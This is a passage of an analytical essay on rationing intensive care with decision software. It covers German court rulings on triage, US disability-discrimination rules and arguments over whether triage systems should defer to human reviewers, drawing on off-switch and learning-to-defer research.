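A lottery also protects patients from errors in their scores. The woman with cerebral palsy in the opening case would have the same chance as the other patient, whatever her score on the coma scale. But someone would still have to decide who may enter the draw, and a biased judgement could exclude her.

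Another difficulty is that the example assumes all 200 patients are waiting at once, whereas patients with respiratory failure arrive hour by hour. The hospital could give each new arrival a fixed chance of a bed, based on how many patients it expects. If it overestimates demand, it will turn people away while beds stand empty, and if it underestimates demand, the last arrivals will have no chance of a bed.

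### Germany's dignity cases

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner if nothing else could save the people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck this power down on 15 February 2006. It ruled that the constitution did not allow the federation to use military weapons in this way. It also ruled that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others, which violated their right to life and their dignity. The court rejected the argument that the passengers were about to die anyway, because a life has the same protection however little of it remains. It found no violation of these rights in shooting down a plane with only the attackers aboard.

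The judgment is a clear example of a limit that may not be crossed even to save more lives, but it doesn't settle how to ration beds. A hospital that gives a free bed to the likelier survivor doesn't kill the other patient. The comparison is closer when a doctor takes a ventilator from a patient it is keeping alive and gives it to another.

The court ruled on triage on 16 December 2021. Disabled people had complained that parliament left rationing to the recommendations of medical societies. The court agreed that this breached the constitution, under which nobody may be disadvantaged because of a disability, as Reuters' *German court rules that the disabled must get fair triage treatment* (2021) reported. It accepted the current, short-term probability of survival as a criterion, and did not order equal rates or a lottery. It found that such criteria were compatible with the principle that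 the state may not weigh one life against another. The judges were concerned about how doctors might apply the criterion. In *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, Germany's disability organisations quote the judges' warning that doctors might stereotypically associate disability with a poor chance of recovery.

### Section 5c and the order that voided it

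Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany* summarises its provisions:

- Doctors had to allocate intensive care by the current and short-term probability of survival alone.
- They could not use disability, age or frailty as criteria.
- Two doctors, each with at least two years' experience of intensive care, had to examine the patients independently and agree.
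- Once a patient had a bed or ventilator, doctors could not take it away to give it to someone else, a practice known as ex-post triage.

A computer could have estimated the probabilities, but under the section the two doctors decided the allocation. The section therefore combined fixed limits with a human decision in every case.

Fourteen specialists in emergency and intensive care medicine challenged the section with the support of the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union. The court declared section 5c void in an order dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November. It held that the section interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their occupation, which article 12(1) of the constitution protects, and that only a law within the federation's powers could justify the interference. The federation may legislate to fight communicable diseases, but section 5c dealt with a consequence of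 a pandemic, the shortage of beds, which is a matter for the Länder, Germany's 16 federal states. The court did not reject the limits themselves. Two of the eight judges dissented, according to the Library of Congress.

The court found that the federation lacked the power to enact section 5c, so it did not examine whether the section's content was constitutional. In 2006 it had found a similar lack of power but ruled on dignity anyway. The doctors also invoked freedom of conscience, but that complaint failed because they described their work in general and no specific treatment decisions. The court has therefore left open whether the constitution allows, or even requires, a ban on ex-post triage.

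The law firm Heuking, in *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), advised that doctors may now allocate scarce beds at their own discretion, within their professional duties. Prosecutors can no longer charge doctors for departing from section 5c, but the duty to protect disabled patients that the court announced in 2021 remains. A Verfassungsblog commentary, *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025), complained that the court had faulted "the legislature" for failing to act, then told the federal parliament four years later that it was not the legislature in question.

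The Länder have moved slowly. In *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025), the Deutscher Behindertenrat warned that patients' protection might soon depend on where they live. In *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (Wahlen, 2025), the Green politician Catrin Wahlen asked the Berlin government which rules applied in the meantime. The government did not name any, replying that Berlin had no shortage at present and that all 16 Länder should adopt the same rules. In Bremen, the opposition Christian Democrats proposed an interim rule in January 2026 in the motion *Menschenwürde garantieren* (CDU-Fraktion in der Bremischen Bürgerschaft, 2026).

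In June 2026, four and a half years after the court told parliament to act without delay, the health ministers of the Länder agreed without a dissenting vote that Germany needs a statute to protect disabled people and give doctors legal certainty (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift*, 2026). But they also commissioned a legal opinion on whether the Länder can pass one compatible with constitutional rights, or whether it has to be a federal law.

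### US rules on disability and decision tools

US limits come mainly from civil rights laws that apply to hospitals receiving federal money. One of these, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, bans disability discrimination, and a regulation HHS issued under it in May 2024 expressly applies the ban to allocating and withdrawing treatment. A hospital may not deny treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, because it thinks the patient will burden others, or because it believes a disabled person's life is worth less. It also may not deny treatment by using a measure that discounts the value of extending a disabled person's life. The regulation allows genuine medical reasons, so a hospital can still consider short-term survival if it assesses each patient individually.

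HHS issued another regulation that spring, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It forbids hospitals to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as AI models. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure these characteristics and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

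This is weaker than Germany's list of forbidden criteria, because a hospital may keep age in a survival model if it takes reasonable steps against discrimination. It could also miss the error in the opening case. The coma scale is meant to measure consciousness and picks up a speech disability only by accident, so a hospital that searches its software for a field labelled "disability" won't find the problem. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would have to notice the error first.

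Both regulations have been challenged in court, mostly over other subjects. In October 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi struck down parts of the Section 1557 regulation that concerned gender identity but left the provision on decision tools in place. Texas and 16 other states sued over the Section 504 regulation in September 2024. They objected mainly to its treatment of gender dysphoria and its rules on care outside institutions, but they originally asked the court to set aside the whole regulation, which would have removed its triage protections too.

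### When limits are badly drawn or conflict

Germany's ban on ex-post triage shows how one limit can defeat the purpose of the rules around it. *Für eine Neuregelung der pandemiebedingten Triage* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) argued that the ban made all the other triage rules practically irrelevant. If a patient with a 10 percent chance of survival takes the last bed on Monday, doctors cannot reassign it to a patient with a 70 percent chance who arrives on Tuesday. They can apply the survival criterion only when two patients are waiting for the same free bed. In a full hospital, the result is close to first come, first served.

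The Deutscher Behindertenrat still wants to keep the ban, arguing that doctors should not break off medically sensible treatment because someone else supposedly has better short-term odds. The 2006 judgment offers most support on this point, since the patient already being treated would die because of what the doctors did to her. She would also have reason to fear being compared with each new patient who arrives. But the ban may harm some of the people it is meant to help, because a doctor who knows she can't withdraw a ventilator may be more reluctant to try it on a patient with uncertain prospects.

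The survival criterion in Section 5c was also flawed, because it referred to the probability of survival rather than how much intensive care would raise it. Read literally, it would put Anna, the likelier survivor in the earlier example, ahead of Ben, who would gain more from the ventilator. The section also applied only when a communicable disease had at least contributed to the shortage, so it would not have bound a hospital rationing beds after a train crash. The health ministers' resolution of June 2026 refers to scarce life-saving resources in general, which would close that gap.

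Limits can also conflict with each other. In the 100-bed example, equal access means 50 beds for each group. Because a bed helps group A more, this saves 30 people in group A and 25 in group B. A committee that wanted to save an equal number of lives in each group would have to give group A about 45 beds and group B about 55. The total saved would fall slightly, from 55 to about 54.5. No allocation of all 100 beds provides both equal access and equal numbers of lives saved, though both sound like equal treatment.

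Equal rates also conflict with a ban on considering group membership. A program that is given each patient's expected benefit, but not her group, will give every bed to group A. To reach equal rates, it has to use group membership to put some group B patients ahead of people with better odds. If the groups differ by race, a patient who loses a bed this way could reasonably call it direct discrimination. The conflict is milder for disability in Germany, because the constitution forbids disadvantaging people because of a disability but does not forbid favouring them.

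### What a programmer would have to interpret

Section 5c told doctors to ignore age but consider the probability of survival, which age helps to predict. It does not specify whether a model could use age to estimate a patient's odds or had to leave it out completely. The same question arises for chronic illness. The Deutscher Behindertenrat accepts that other illnesses may count, but only if they directly affect the patient's prospect of surviving intensive care. It rejects the use of standard scales to grade frailty and wants each patient assessed individually, without generalisations about types of patient.

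That last demand is hard to reconcile with any automated score. A model estimates a patient's odds from the outcomes of similar patients, which is a generalisation even when it is accurate. Doctors generalise from past patients too, though less explicitly. If a court applied the demand strictly, hospitals could not use predictive scores in triage at all, while a loose reading would let a model use dozens of measurements closely associated with disability, as long as none was explicitly labelled as disability.

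The biggest disagreement is over whether deciding by probability of survival means that the patient with the highest probability goes first. The Deutscher Behindertenrat says doctors must not compare probabilities among patients who all have a concrete prospect of surviving. On this view the criterion is a threshold, and the hospital needs some other way to choose among the patients who pass it, such as a lottery. If both groups in the 100-bed example pass, ranking patients by their probability of survival saves 60 lives and a lottery saves 55.

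The Deutscher Behindertenrat does not say how high a patient's chance of survival must be to count as a concrete prospect. Doctors can leave the word vague until they have to decide a case, but a programmer has to set a number. If the threshold is 1 percent, a patient with almost no chance of surviving has the same claim to the last bed as one who would probably live. If it is 40 percent, some of the disabled patients the limit was meant to protect may be excluded from the draw.

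## The case for stopping and asking a person

A programmer who puts a number on "a concrete prospect" of surviving decides who may enter the draw for the last bed. Supporters of deferral don't want the programmer to make that decision alone. They would let the system allocate a bed when every reasonable number gives the same result, and have it stop and ask a person when the result depends on which number is chosen.

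Supporters of asking a person see a conflict between saving the most lives and obeying a limit as a warning sign. Pursuing the aim the system was given would break a rule that people also care about. The aim may leave something out, the limit may cover a case that nobody considered when writing it, or the prediction may rest on a misleading measurement. The system's calculations can't show which is true, but a person may know. In the opening case, a nurse at the bedside can see that the woman with cerebral palsy is wide awake.

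### When a conflict shows that the aim is incomplete

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law (2015) faced such a conflict when it wrote the state's ventilator guidelines, which aimed to save the most lives. Nursing homes and other chronic care facilities in New York had an estimated 1,902 ventilators. Judging long-term ventilator users by the same criteria as everyone else might have saved the most lives, because hospitals could have given those users' ventilators to influenza patients who had previously been healthy. The task force rejected this plan, objecting that the survivors would not include disabled people and that it "makes victims of the disabled". It let people in chronic care facilities keep their ventilators, and justified this partly by a social norm of protecting vulnerable people, which was not one of the five ethical principles behind the guidelines.

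A program whose only goal was to save the most lives would have recommended taking the ventilators. The task force realised the goal was incomplete when it saw what that goal would require.

Supporters of advance commitment can claim this example too, because a committee settled the matter years before anyone needed the guidelines, but the settlement didn't last. The guidelines still applied the ordinary criteria to long-term users who came to a hospital, so these patients could lose their ventilators. Disability Rights New York filed a federal complaint about the guidelines on 7 April 2020, and the New York Civil Liberties Union (2020) wrote to HHS about it nine days later. A model policy for hospitals, the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), forbids taking a ventilator that a patient uses for a chronic condition,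 even in hospital.

The philosopher W. D. Ross described this kind of conflict in 1930. He thought people have several "prima facie" duties, each of which counts for something but can give way to a stronger one. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) repeats his example of someone who can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise. The promise still counts, but preventing the accident matters more. Saving an extra life and not disadvantaging a disabled patient could both be duties of this kind. If neither always outweighs the other, no fixed ranking of the two will be right in every case.

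Even a rule that everyone accepts can have more than one reasonable reading, a problem that *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) calls ethical uncertainty. Germany's survival criterion could be read as a ranking or a threshold, and more data about patients would not have shown which was correct.

### How much asking is worth

The mathematical case for asking comes from research on whether a machine would let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot built to do what is best for a person but uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it.

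Let U be the true value of the action to the person, and let 0 be the value of not acting. If the robot decides alone, the best it can do is act when the average value of U is above zero, which yields max(E[U], 0). A person who knows U allows the action only when it is good, which yields E[max(U, 0)]. The value of asking is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The expected gain from asking a person can't be negative, because the person blocks bad actions and allows good ones. It is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

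Suppose a system proposes to give the last ventilator to one patient instead of another. This choice has an 80 percent chance of being the better one, worth +1 compared with the alternative, and a 20 percent chance of being badly wrong, worth −2, because the system has counted something against the other patient that it should have ignored.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keep to the alternative | 0 |
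| Act without asking | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Ask a perfect judge | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Ask a judge who is wrong with probability *e* | 0.8(1 − *e*) − 0.4*e* = 0.8 − 1.2*e* |

A reviewer who makes mistakes sometimes stops the good action and sometimes allows the bad one. If *e* is the reviewer's error rate, asking beats acting when 0.8 − 1.2*e* is more than 0.4, so *e* must be below one third. A reviewer who is wrong a quarter of the time would still improve the decision.

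The result changes when the system is more likely to be right. If the chance of the bad outcome is only 2 percent, acting yields 0.94 and asking yields 0.98 − 1.02*e*, so asking is better only if the reviewer's error rate, *e*, is below 4 percent. A reviewer with a 10 percent error rate would help in the 80/20 case but do harm here. The argument therefore supports asking only about selected cases. It also assumes that the system's proposals are wrong more often when they conflict with a limit, which would have to be tested.

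Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. They also warn that, although an overconfident machine is hard to correct, designers can make a machine so unsure of itself that it is of little use. A triage system that stopped for every patient would return all the work to the staff it was supposed to help.

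The calculation also assumes that asking does no harm. If waiting for an answer causes a loss of 0.1 in the example, asking is worthwhile only if the reviewer's error rate is below one quarter. For a patient in respiratory failure, the loss from a delay can be far larger.

### Who has the missing information

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the machine does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It proves that the machine can always defer without losing anything if a rational person has all its information, and that it never needs to defer if it has all the person's information.

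Triage usually falls between these extremes. The software has every laboratory value, but the staff may know that a patient's slurred speech dates from birth. Garber and colleagues give the example of an assistant that deletes files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the deletion code is written for. Running code for the old system is worth +3 on an old computer and −1 on a new one. Running code for the new system is worth +5 on a new computer and −5 on an old one, because it crashes the old computer.

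If the assistant always asks, the user doesn't know which code she is approving. The best she can do is refuse on an old computer and agree on a new one, for an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75.

A triage officer who sees only a recommendation and a button to approve it is in the user's position. Garber and colleagues found that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. A hospital could therefore show the officer the evidence behind the recommendation, or let her enter the missing fact and have the system recalculate. The effect of passing on only some of the information is less predictable. In some of their examples, the machine should defer less often when the person is given more information.

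### Running the allocation twice

A hospital can build the trigger by having the system solve the same allocation problem twice. The first run finds the allocation that saves the most expected lives. The second finds the best allocation that also respects the limit. If the two are the same, there is no conflict and the system proceeds. If they differ, the system calculates how many expected lives the limit would lose:

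Loss = V(best allocation without the limit) − V(best allocation with it)

The system has to calculate V, the expected number of lives saved, with the same full prediction each time. If the limit removes a measurement from the model, the reduced model may show no loss simply because it lacks the measurement needed to detect one.

Suppose a hospital's survival model uses a frailty grade, which reflects how much help a person needs in daily life. The scale is the same for everyone but tends to count against disabled people, so the hospital has adopted a provisional limit under which the ranking may not depend on the grade. The system stops if the expected loss is 0.05 lives or more. Carla, who has a long-term disability, and David both need the last bed.

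| Situation | Carla's gain | David's gain | First without the limit | First with the limit | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 60 points | 30 points | Carla | Carla | 0 | Carla gets the bed |
| Near tie | 50 points | 52 points | David | Carla | 0.02 lives | Carla gets the bed |
| Serious conflict | 30 points | 55 points | David | Carla | 0.25 lives | The system stops |

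In the serious conflict, the reviewer should first check the prediction. If Carla's frailty grade reflects a stable disability that has no effect on her recovery, the loss of 0.25 lives may not be real. If the grade reflects a recent decline, the loss is probably real, and the reviewer has to decide whether that loss justifies using the grade.

The system should also stop if there is serious doubt about whether either allocation is lawful, even if the loss is small. Following a limit can be unlawful. For example, it might be unlawful to require equal access rates for racial groups. Lawyers could mark each limit and measurement in advance as legally settled or disputed, and the system could stop whenever a disputed one changes who gets the bed.

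This design still requires settling values in advance, because someone has to choose the figure of 0.05. A threshold for single cases can also miss a large total loss. A thousand near ties would lose 20 expected lives without the system asking anyone, so the hospital would need to track the sum as well. In the earlier example with 100 beds, the system would ask too often. A 20-point cap on the gap between the groups moves 40 beds, losing 0.1 expected lives for each, and the system would stop 40 times over the same question. Asking once about the cap would make more sense.

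Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose something similar for driverless vehicles. Designers define in advance when a ranking of values guides the vehicle and when the vehicle has to hand over. The paper distinguishes giving someone responsibility for resolving a conflict from giving them control of the vehicle. A hospital could use the same distinction by having a reviewer decide between Carla and David while the system continues to allocate the other beds.

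### What triage officers and committees may decide

The hospital also has to choose who reviews a case, what they see, how long they have and what they record. Crisis standards of care already contain answers to these questions, because most take the decision away from the treating doctor. New York's guidelines assign it to a triage officer or a committee. The task force thought that making the decision would conflict with treating doctors' duty to their own patients, and it recommended an odd number of committee members to prevent ties.

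The officer in New York never meets the patient. Han and Koch (2020), in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, explain that the officer decides from data that the treating doctor supplies, and may not compare patients with one another because comparisons could intensify existing bias. A ban on comparisons would be difficult for a deferral system to follow. Carla and David are in conflict only because they need the same bed, and a reviewer who sees only Carla's file can't tell how choosing her would affect David. An officer who works only from the data also may not learn that a low coma score reflects a speech disability.

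The University of Pittsburgh gives the decision to a doctor experienced in critical care, with a nurse and an administrator to help if the hospital can spare them. The team should try to finish the first assessment within 90 minutes of recognising that a patient will probably need intensive care. Until then, staff may put the patient on a ventilator temporarily, which is effectively the default. A separate team periodically checks the decisions for disparities by race, disability and income.

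But the officer may not apply principles that the policy doesn't contain, or decide that the policy itself gives the wrong answer. She can correct a score, and the policy requires her to make sure that a disability with no effect on short-term survival doesn't affect the score. That requirement would help the woman in the opening case.

The appeals process doesn't allow objections to the framework either. When a patient doesn't get a bed, an appeal can claim only that the team miscalculated the score or misapplied a tie-breaker, and the team then rechecks its own calculation. When the team wants to withdraw a ventilator, an appeal goes to an independent committee of at least three members, which decides by majority, by telephone if necessary. People therefore make every decision under Pittsburgh's policy, but mainly by applying a rule, whereas supporters of deferral want a person to judge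 whether the rule fits the case.

An appeal also requires someone to make it. The *Crisis Care Continuum Guidelines* (2021) of AHMC Healthcare, a Californian hospital group, come closer to deferral. A review committee hears appeals and also examines every assessment that could lead staff to reallocate life-sustaining treatment, so even a patient with no relatives to object gets a review.

ASPR TRACIE, a US government information service for emergency planners, drew on experience with COVID-19 for its *Template* for hospital rationing plans. The *Template* reports that hospitals struggled to decide when to call a triage team and that the teams often had the wrong members for the problem, which left many clinicians to ration care without support. It proposes more consultation as the consequences of a decision become more serious. Clinicians make low-consequence decisions themselves, such as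 assigning the best-equipped ventilators to the most complex patients. If they have to shorten dialysis or ration a drug, they consult someone. If they have to withdraw life support, or if several patients compete for it, the decision goes to a team that includes the chief medical officer, two critical care clinicians who are not treating the patient, and an ethicist.

This trigger depends on how much harm a decision could do, while the two-run trigger depends on whether the decision conflicts with a limit. A hospital could use both, because withdrawing a ventilator is serious even when every rule supports it.

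### Learning when to defer

Computer scientists have worked on a related problem for decades, usually with prediction errors in mind. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a program that classifies things should decline to answer. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs *c*, the program should decline when

P(the program is wrong) ≥ *c*

Chow's rule treats declining as equally costly every time. In a hospital, the cost depends on how well the person who receives the case will handle it. Research on "learning to defer" adds that person's errors to the calculation. In the version that Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, describe, the system should hand over a case when

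expected loss of the model − expected loss of the person ≥ *c*

Here *c* covers only the cost of asking, such as the reviewer's time. The two rules can give opposite answers. Suppose a model has to predict whether each of two patients will need intensive care:

| Patient | Model's chance of error | Reviewer's chance of error | Chow's rule, *c* = 20% | Learning to defer, *c* = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
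| Eva | 30% | 35% | Hands over | Keeps the case |
| Farid | 12% | 2% | Keeps the case | Hands over |

Eva's case is hard for everyone, so asking about it wastes the reviewer's time. The model has little uncertainty about Farid's case, but the reviewer would do much better than the model, perhaps because she has heard his medical history. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the best rule does not simply defer wherever the model is most uncertain.

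A hospital may have only enough staff to review, say, 5 percent of cases. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that the best policy under such a limit is to hand over the cases where the model's expected error exceeds the person's by the most. They also showed that a model trained to handle every case can be the wrong one to use once people take some of those cases. It is usually better to train the model for the cases it will still handle.

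Handing some cases to a person can also make a system unfair, even when the model and the person are each fair, as Charusaie and Samadi (2024) warn in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*. Suppose that two groups of 100 patients each contain 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones. Deciding every case, the model would give beds to 30 easy cases and 20 hard ones in group A, and to 20 easy cases and 30 hard ones in group B, so each group would get 50 beds. A human reviewer deciding every case would give beds to half the easy cases and half the hard ones in each group. If the model decides the easy cases and the reviewer decides the hard ones, group A gets 30 + 25 = 55 beds and group B gets 20 + 25 = 45. Charusaie and Samadi therefore train the model and the deferral rule together and apply the fairness limit to the combined result.

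Sometimes the system needs only a fact from a person. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with four possible answers in which the machine has one clue and the expert has another. Each can narrow the answer to two possibilities, so each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them does better. If the expert gives the machine her clue, it can get every answer right. In the opening case, the system could ask whether the patient's speech difficulty is new, then recalculate the patient's score. This takes less of a doctor's time than a full review, but it helps only when the conflict comes from a missing fact.

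*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that deferring to a person is most useful before an irreversible step. Once David is on the ventilator, a reviewer who thinks Carla should have it would have to take it away from him.

### Confident predictions that breach a limit

Learning to defer compares predictions with what happened later. If the model predicted that a patient would die and she lived, the prediction was wrong. Breaching a limit doesn't count as an error in this sense.

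Suppose the model is 99 percent certain that David would gain more from the bed than Carla, and it is right. A reviewer making the same prediction would be wrong 10 percent of the time. The model's expected error minus the reviewer's is 1 − 10 = −9 percentage points, so the system keeps the case and gives David the bed, even though the ranking depends on the disputed frailty grade. Improving the model makes this worse, because the system hands over fewer cases as accuracy rises, while the number of conflicts with the limit may not fall.

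Checking for low confidence doesn't even catch every ordinary mistake. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) tested systems that act only when they are confident, using film recommendations, online shopping and hospital records. This worked well when the uncertainty came from too little data, but much less well when the data lacked context. In a test on film ratings whose patterns had changed over time, using the number of past ratings to decide when to abstain was no more reliable than abstaining at random. The coma scale error is a problem of missing context, because a hospital can have thousands of earlier patients with the same score and still not record why this one can't speak clearly.

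A language model's hesitation isn't a dependable signal of moral conflict either. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave models, most of them now old, the same choices between two kidney patients that people had faced. About 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with 6 percent or less for each model, and the models rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option. But in *Act or Escalate?* (2026), six models handed over between 68 and 100 percent of a set of dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare.

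The hospital therefore needs a separate test for limits. It could add a penalty for each breach to the model's loss, but the system could then trade the limit against other goals, which the limit's supporters wanted to avoid. Charusaie and Samadi's method can instead make the system defer on specified inputs, however confident the prediction, and the two-run trigger could specify those inputs.

Value conflicts also raise a problem for the calculation that justified asking. The reviewer's error rate *e* had a clear meaning there because the action was either good or bad. The hospital can check a prediction by waiting to see whether the patient survives. But if a reviewer chooses Carla because using the frailty grade would be unfair, no later event shows whether the choice was right. If another reviewer would have chosen David, the hospital knows that they disagree but can't calculate an error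 rate for either. The off-switch argument is therefore strongest when the person supplies a missing fact, and weaker when two informed people disagree about what matters.

### Can a person authorise discrimination?

The main objection to deferral is legal. If a hospital's software can't lawfully rank a patient lower because she is disabled, neither can a triage officer. ASPR TRACIE tells human triage teams not to consider race, gender, disability or quality of life. An officer who approves such a ranking when the system requests it would be breaking the law, and may be left with the blame. Even state approval doesn't guarantee that a rule is lawful. New York's health department published the 2015 guidelines, and they still drew a civil rights complaint.

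Supporters of deferral can accept all of this in cases of direct discrimination. The system should block an allocation that treats someone worse because of their disability or race, and no one should have the option to approve it. A person can correct the facts, for example by pointing out that the software has misread a record, but can't waive the ban.

Indirect discrimination is different because it can be lawful if the hospital has a good enough reason. Under British equality law, for example, a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group is lawful if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Saving lives is clearly a legitimate aim, but whether using the frailty grade is proportionate depends on how many lives it saves, how much it disadvantages disabled patients and whether a less harmful measure would work nearly as well. The software can estimate the number of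 lives saved, but a person has to judge whether that gain justifies the disadvantage.

Pittsburgh's policy shows what such a judgement involves. It recommended using LAPS2 instead of SOFA, partly because SOFA overstates Black patients' risk. LAPS2 also appeared more accurate and better calibrated. The policy also recommended subtracting a point from the priority score of patients from the most deprived neighbourhoods, which moves them up the list. This adjustment uses home addresses because of the legal and political barriers to using race.

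Age is neither clearly permitted nor clearly forbidden as a criterion. British law allows even direct age discrimination if it is proportionate. Pittsburgh's policy gives the younger patient priority when two scores are tied, while ASPR TRACIE says that age may count only where it independently helps to predict survival from the illness or injury. A hospital that wants its software to block direct discrimination must first decide which of these policies to follow.

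A harder objection is that indirect discrimination concerns rules. A court would ask whether the hospital's use of the frailty grade was justified, and the answer shouldn't depend on which officer is on duty when Carla arrives. This suggests that a committee should settle that question once, in advance.

Supporters can reply that a rule may be justified in one situation and not in another. With 200 patients for 100 beds, using the grade might save many lives. With 101, it might save almost none and still put a disabled patient last. The hospital might be able to transfer someone instead. A committee could write some of these conditions into the rule, but it can't list measurements that nobody yet suspects.

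ASPR TRACIE describes a way to combine the two. A clinician who faces a decision that no guidance covers calls the intensive care director and the chief medical officer, who decide the case with her. The hospital then writes guidance for similar cases and circulates it to other clinicians. If the hospital also added the ruling to the software, the system could apply it to the next patient like Carla without stopping. After enough rulings, the hospital would have much of the detailed rule that supporters of advance commitment wanted to write at the start, based on cases they might not have imagined.

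## The case for leaving these decisions with people throughout

Once a hospital adds the ruling on Carla's frailty grade to its software, the next patient with a similar disability may lose a bed without anyone considering her case. Supporters of deferral see this as progress, because staff have one fewer question to answer. People who would leave these decisions with staff throughout think the hospital wrongs the next patient, because a ruling about Carla doesn't show that anyone has thought about that patient.

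Software may still advise the staff, but a person makes every decision to refuse life-saving treatment and can depart from the software's advice.

### What the hospital owes a patient it refuses

Suppose a hospital refuses its last intensive care bed to Helen, who is 71 and has a high frailty grade in her records. Her son knows that a nurse graded her two weeks after a hip operation, when Helen could barely stand, and that she now walks to the shops again. He can tell this to a doctor, who can reconsider the decision. A program can use the information only if it has some way to receive it and treat it as relevant, and its designers can't foresee everything a relative might know.

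The doctor can also give reasons. A program could print "frailty grade 6, priority group 3", which shows how it ranked Helen but doesn't justify the ranking. If her son asks why frailty should count at all, the doctor has to defend using it or admit that she can't.

Someone also has to answer for the result. If the refusal was careless and Helen dies, a court can question the doctor and a medical board can suspend her, but neither can do this to a program. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do, because neither the maker nor the user can fully predict it.

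People can use even a simple program to avoid responsibility for a decision. OneZero's *Black-Box Algorithms Shouldn’t Decide Who Gets a Vaccine* describes how Stanford's hospital distributed its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The hospital's rules favoured older staff and departments where many tests had come back positive. Junior doctors often had no fixed department, and only seven of the 1,300 doctors who treated COVID-19 patients qualified. The hospital blamed a "complex algorithm", although it was a set of hand-written rules that people could have checked.

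Supporters of advance commitment can reply that the hospital should answer for its rules as an institution. In 1997, Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed a well-known standard for this, accountability for reasonableness. It says an organisation that limits care should publish its reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, allow appeals, and make sure all this happens. A hospital could meet the standard with a public rule, software that applies it and a person who hears appeals. That would give Helen's son reasons and somebody to sue, but an appeal may come too late if his mother is in respiratory failure, so the disagreement is mostly about whether someone must listen before the decision.

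Current practice gives patients less of a hearing than the argument requires. *Admission to intensive care* (Joynt and Schwarz, 2026), a review of decisions about patients aged 80 or over, recommends that doctors normally decide together with the patient or her family. When beds run short, however, fair distribution takes priority, because one patient's wishes can't settle who gets a bed that several patients need.

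Helen's son could accept having no say over who gets the bed and still expect a chance to correct the facts. But New York's triage officer never meets the patient, and Pittsburgh's appeals cover little more than errors in applying the policy. If the hospital owes Helen a hearing, those human systems would have to change too.

### Who chooses the cases that people see

Deferral would send some patients' cases to a person, but the system would select which ones. Critics regard that selection as most of the moral decision. Someone had to choose the disputed measurements and the threshold of 0.05 lives for the two-run trigger, and the software alone decides the case of every patient who doesn't meet those conditions.

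Suppose a program ranks 1,000 patients and refers 50 to a reviewer. It gives 40 of the 1,000 the wrong priority because it treats a stable disability as acute illness, and only ten of those 40 are among the patients referred. Even if the reviewer corrects all ten, 30 patients still have the wrong priority. She may also conclude that such errors are rare, because she has seen only ten.

People filter cases too. A ward nurse decides when to call a doctor, and the doctor decides whom to refer to intensive care, so some patients never come to the triage officer's attention. But the nurse and the doctor have seen the patient, and someone can ask them why they didn't refer her. A hospital could reduce people's advantage over the program by also sending the reviewer a random sample of the cases that the program would otherwise decide alone. The sample would show how often the program fails to ask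 for a review when one is needed, though most of the patients it misses would still not get one.

### The argument against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) attack automated decisions more broadly in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They criticise software that organisations use to make decisions about individuals based on machine-learning predictions of their future. They looked for seven flaws in eight such programs, including ones for bail, child protection, hiring and medical risk, and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every program. They concluded that people should presume such software illegitimate until its developers and users justify it.

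Several of the flaws also occur in triage. An accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision, as when a ranking by chance of survival gives the ventilator to Anna even though Ben would gain more from it. A program may also predict something that is easy to measure instead of what matters. ImpactPro, a program that selects patients for extra care, predicted their healthcare costs as a stand-in for their needs. People with poor access to care can have serious needs but low costs.

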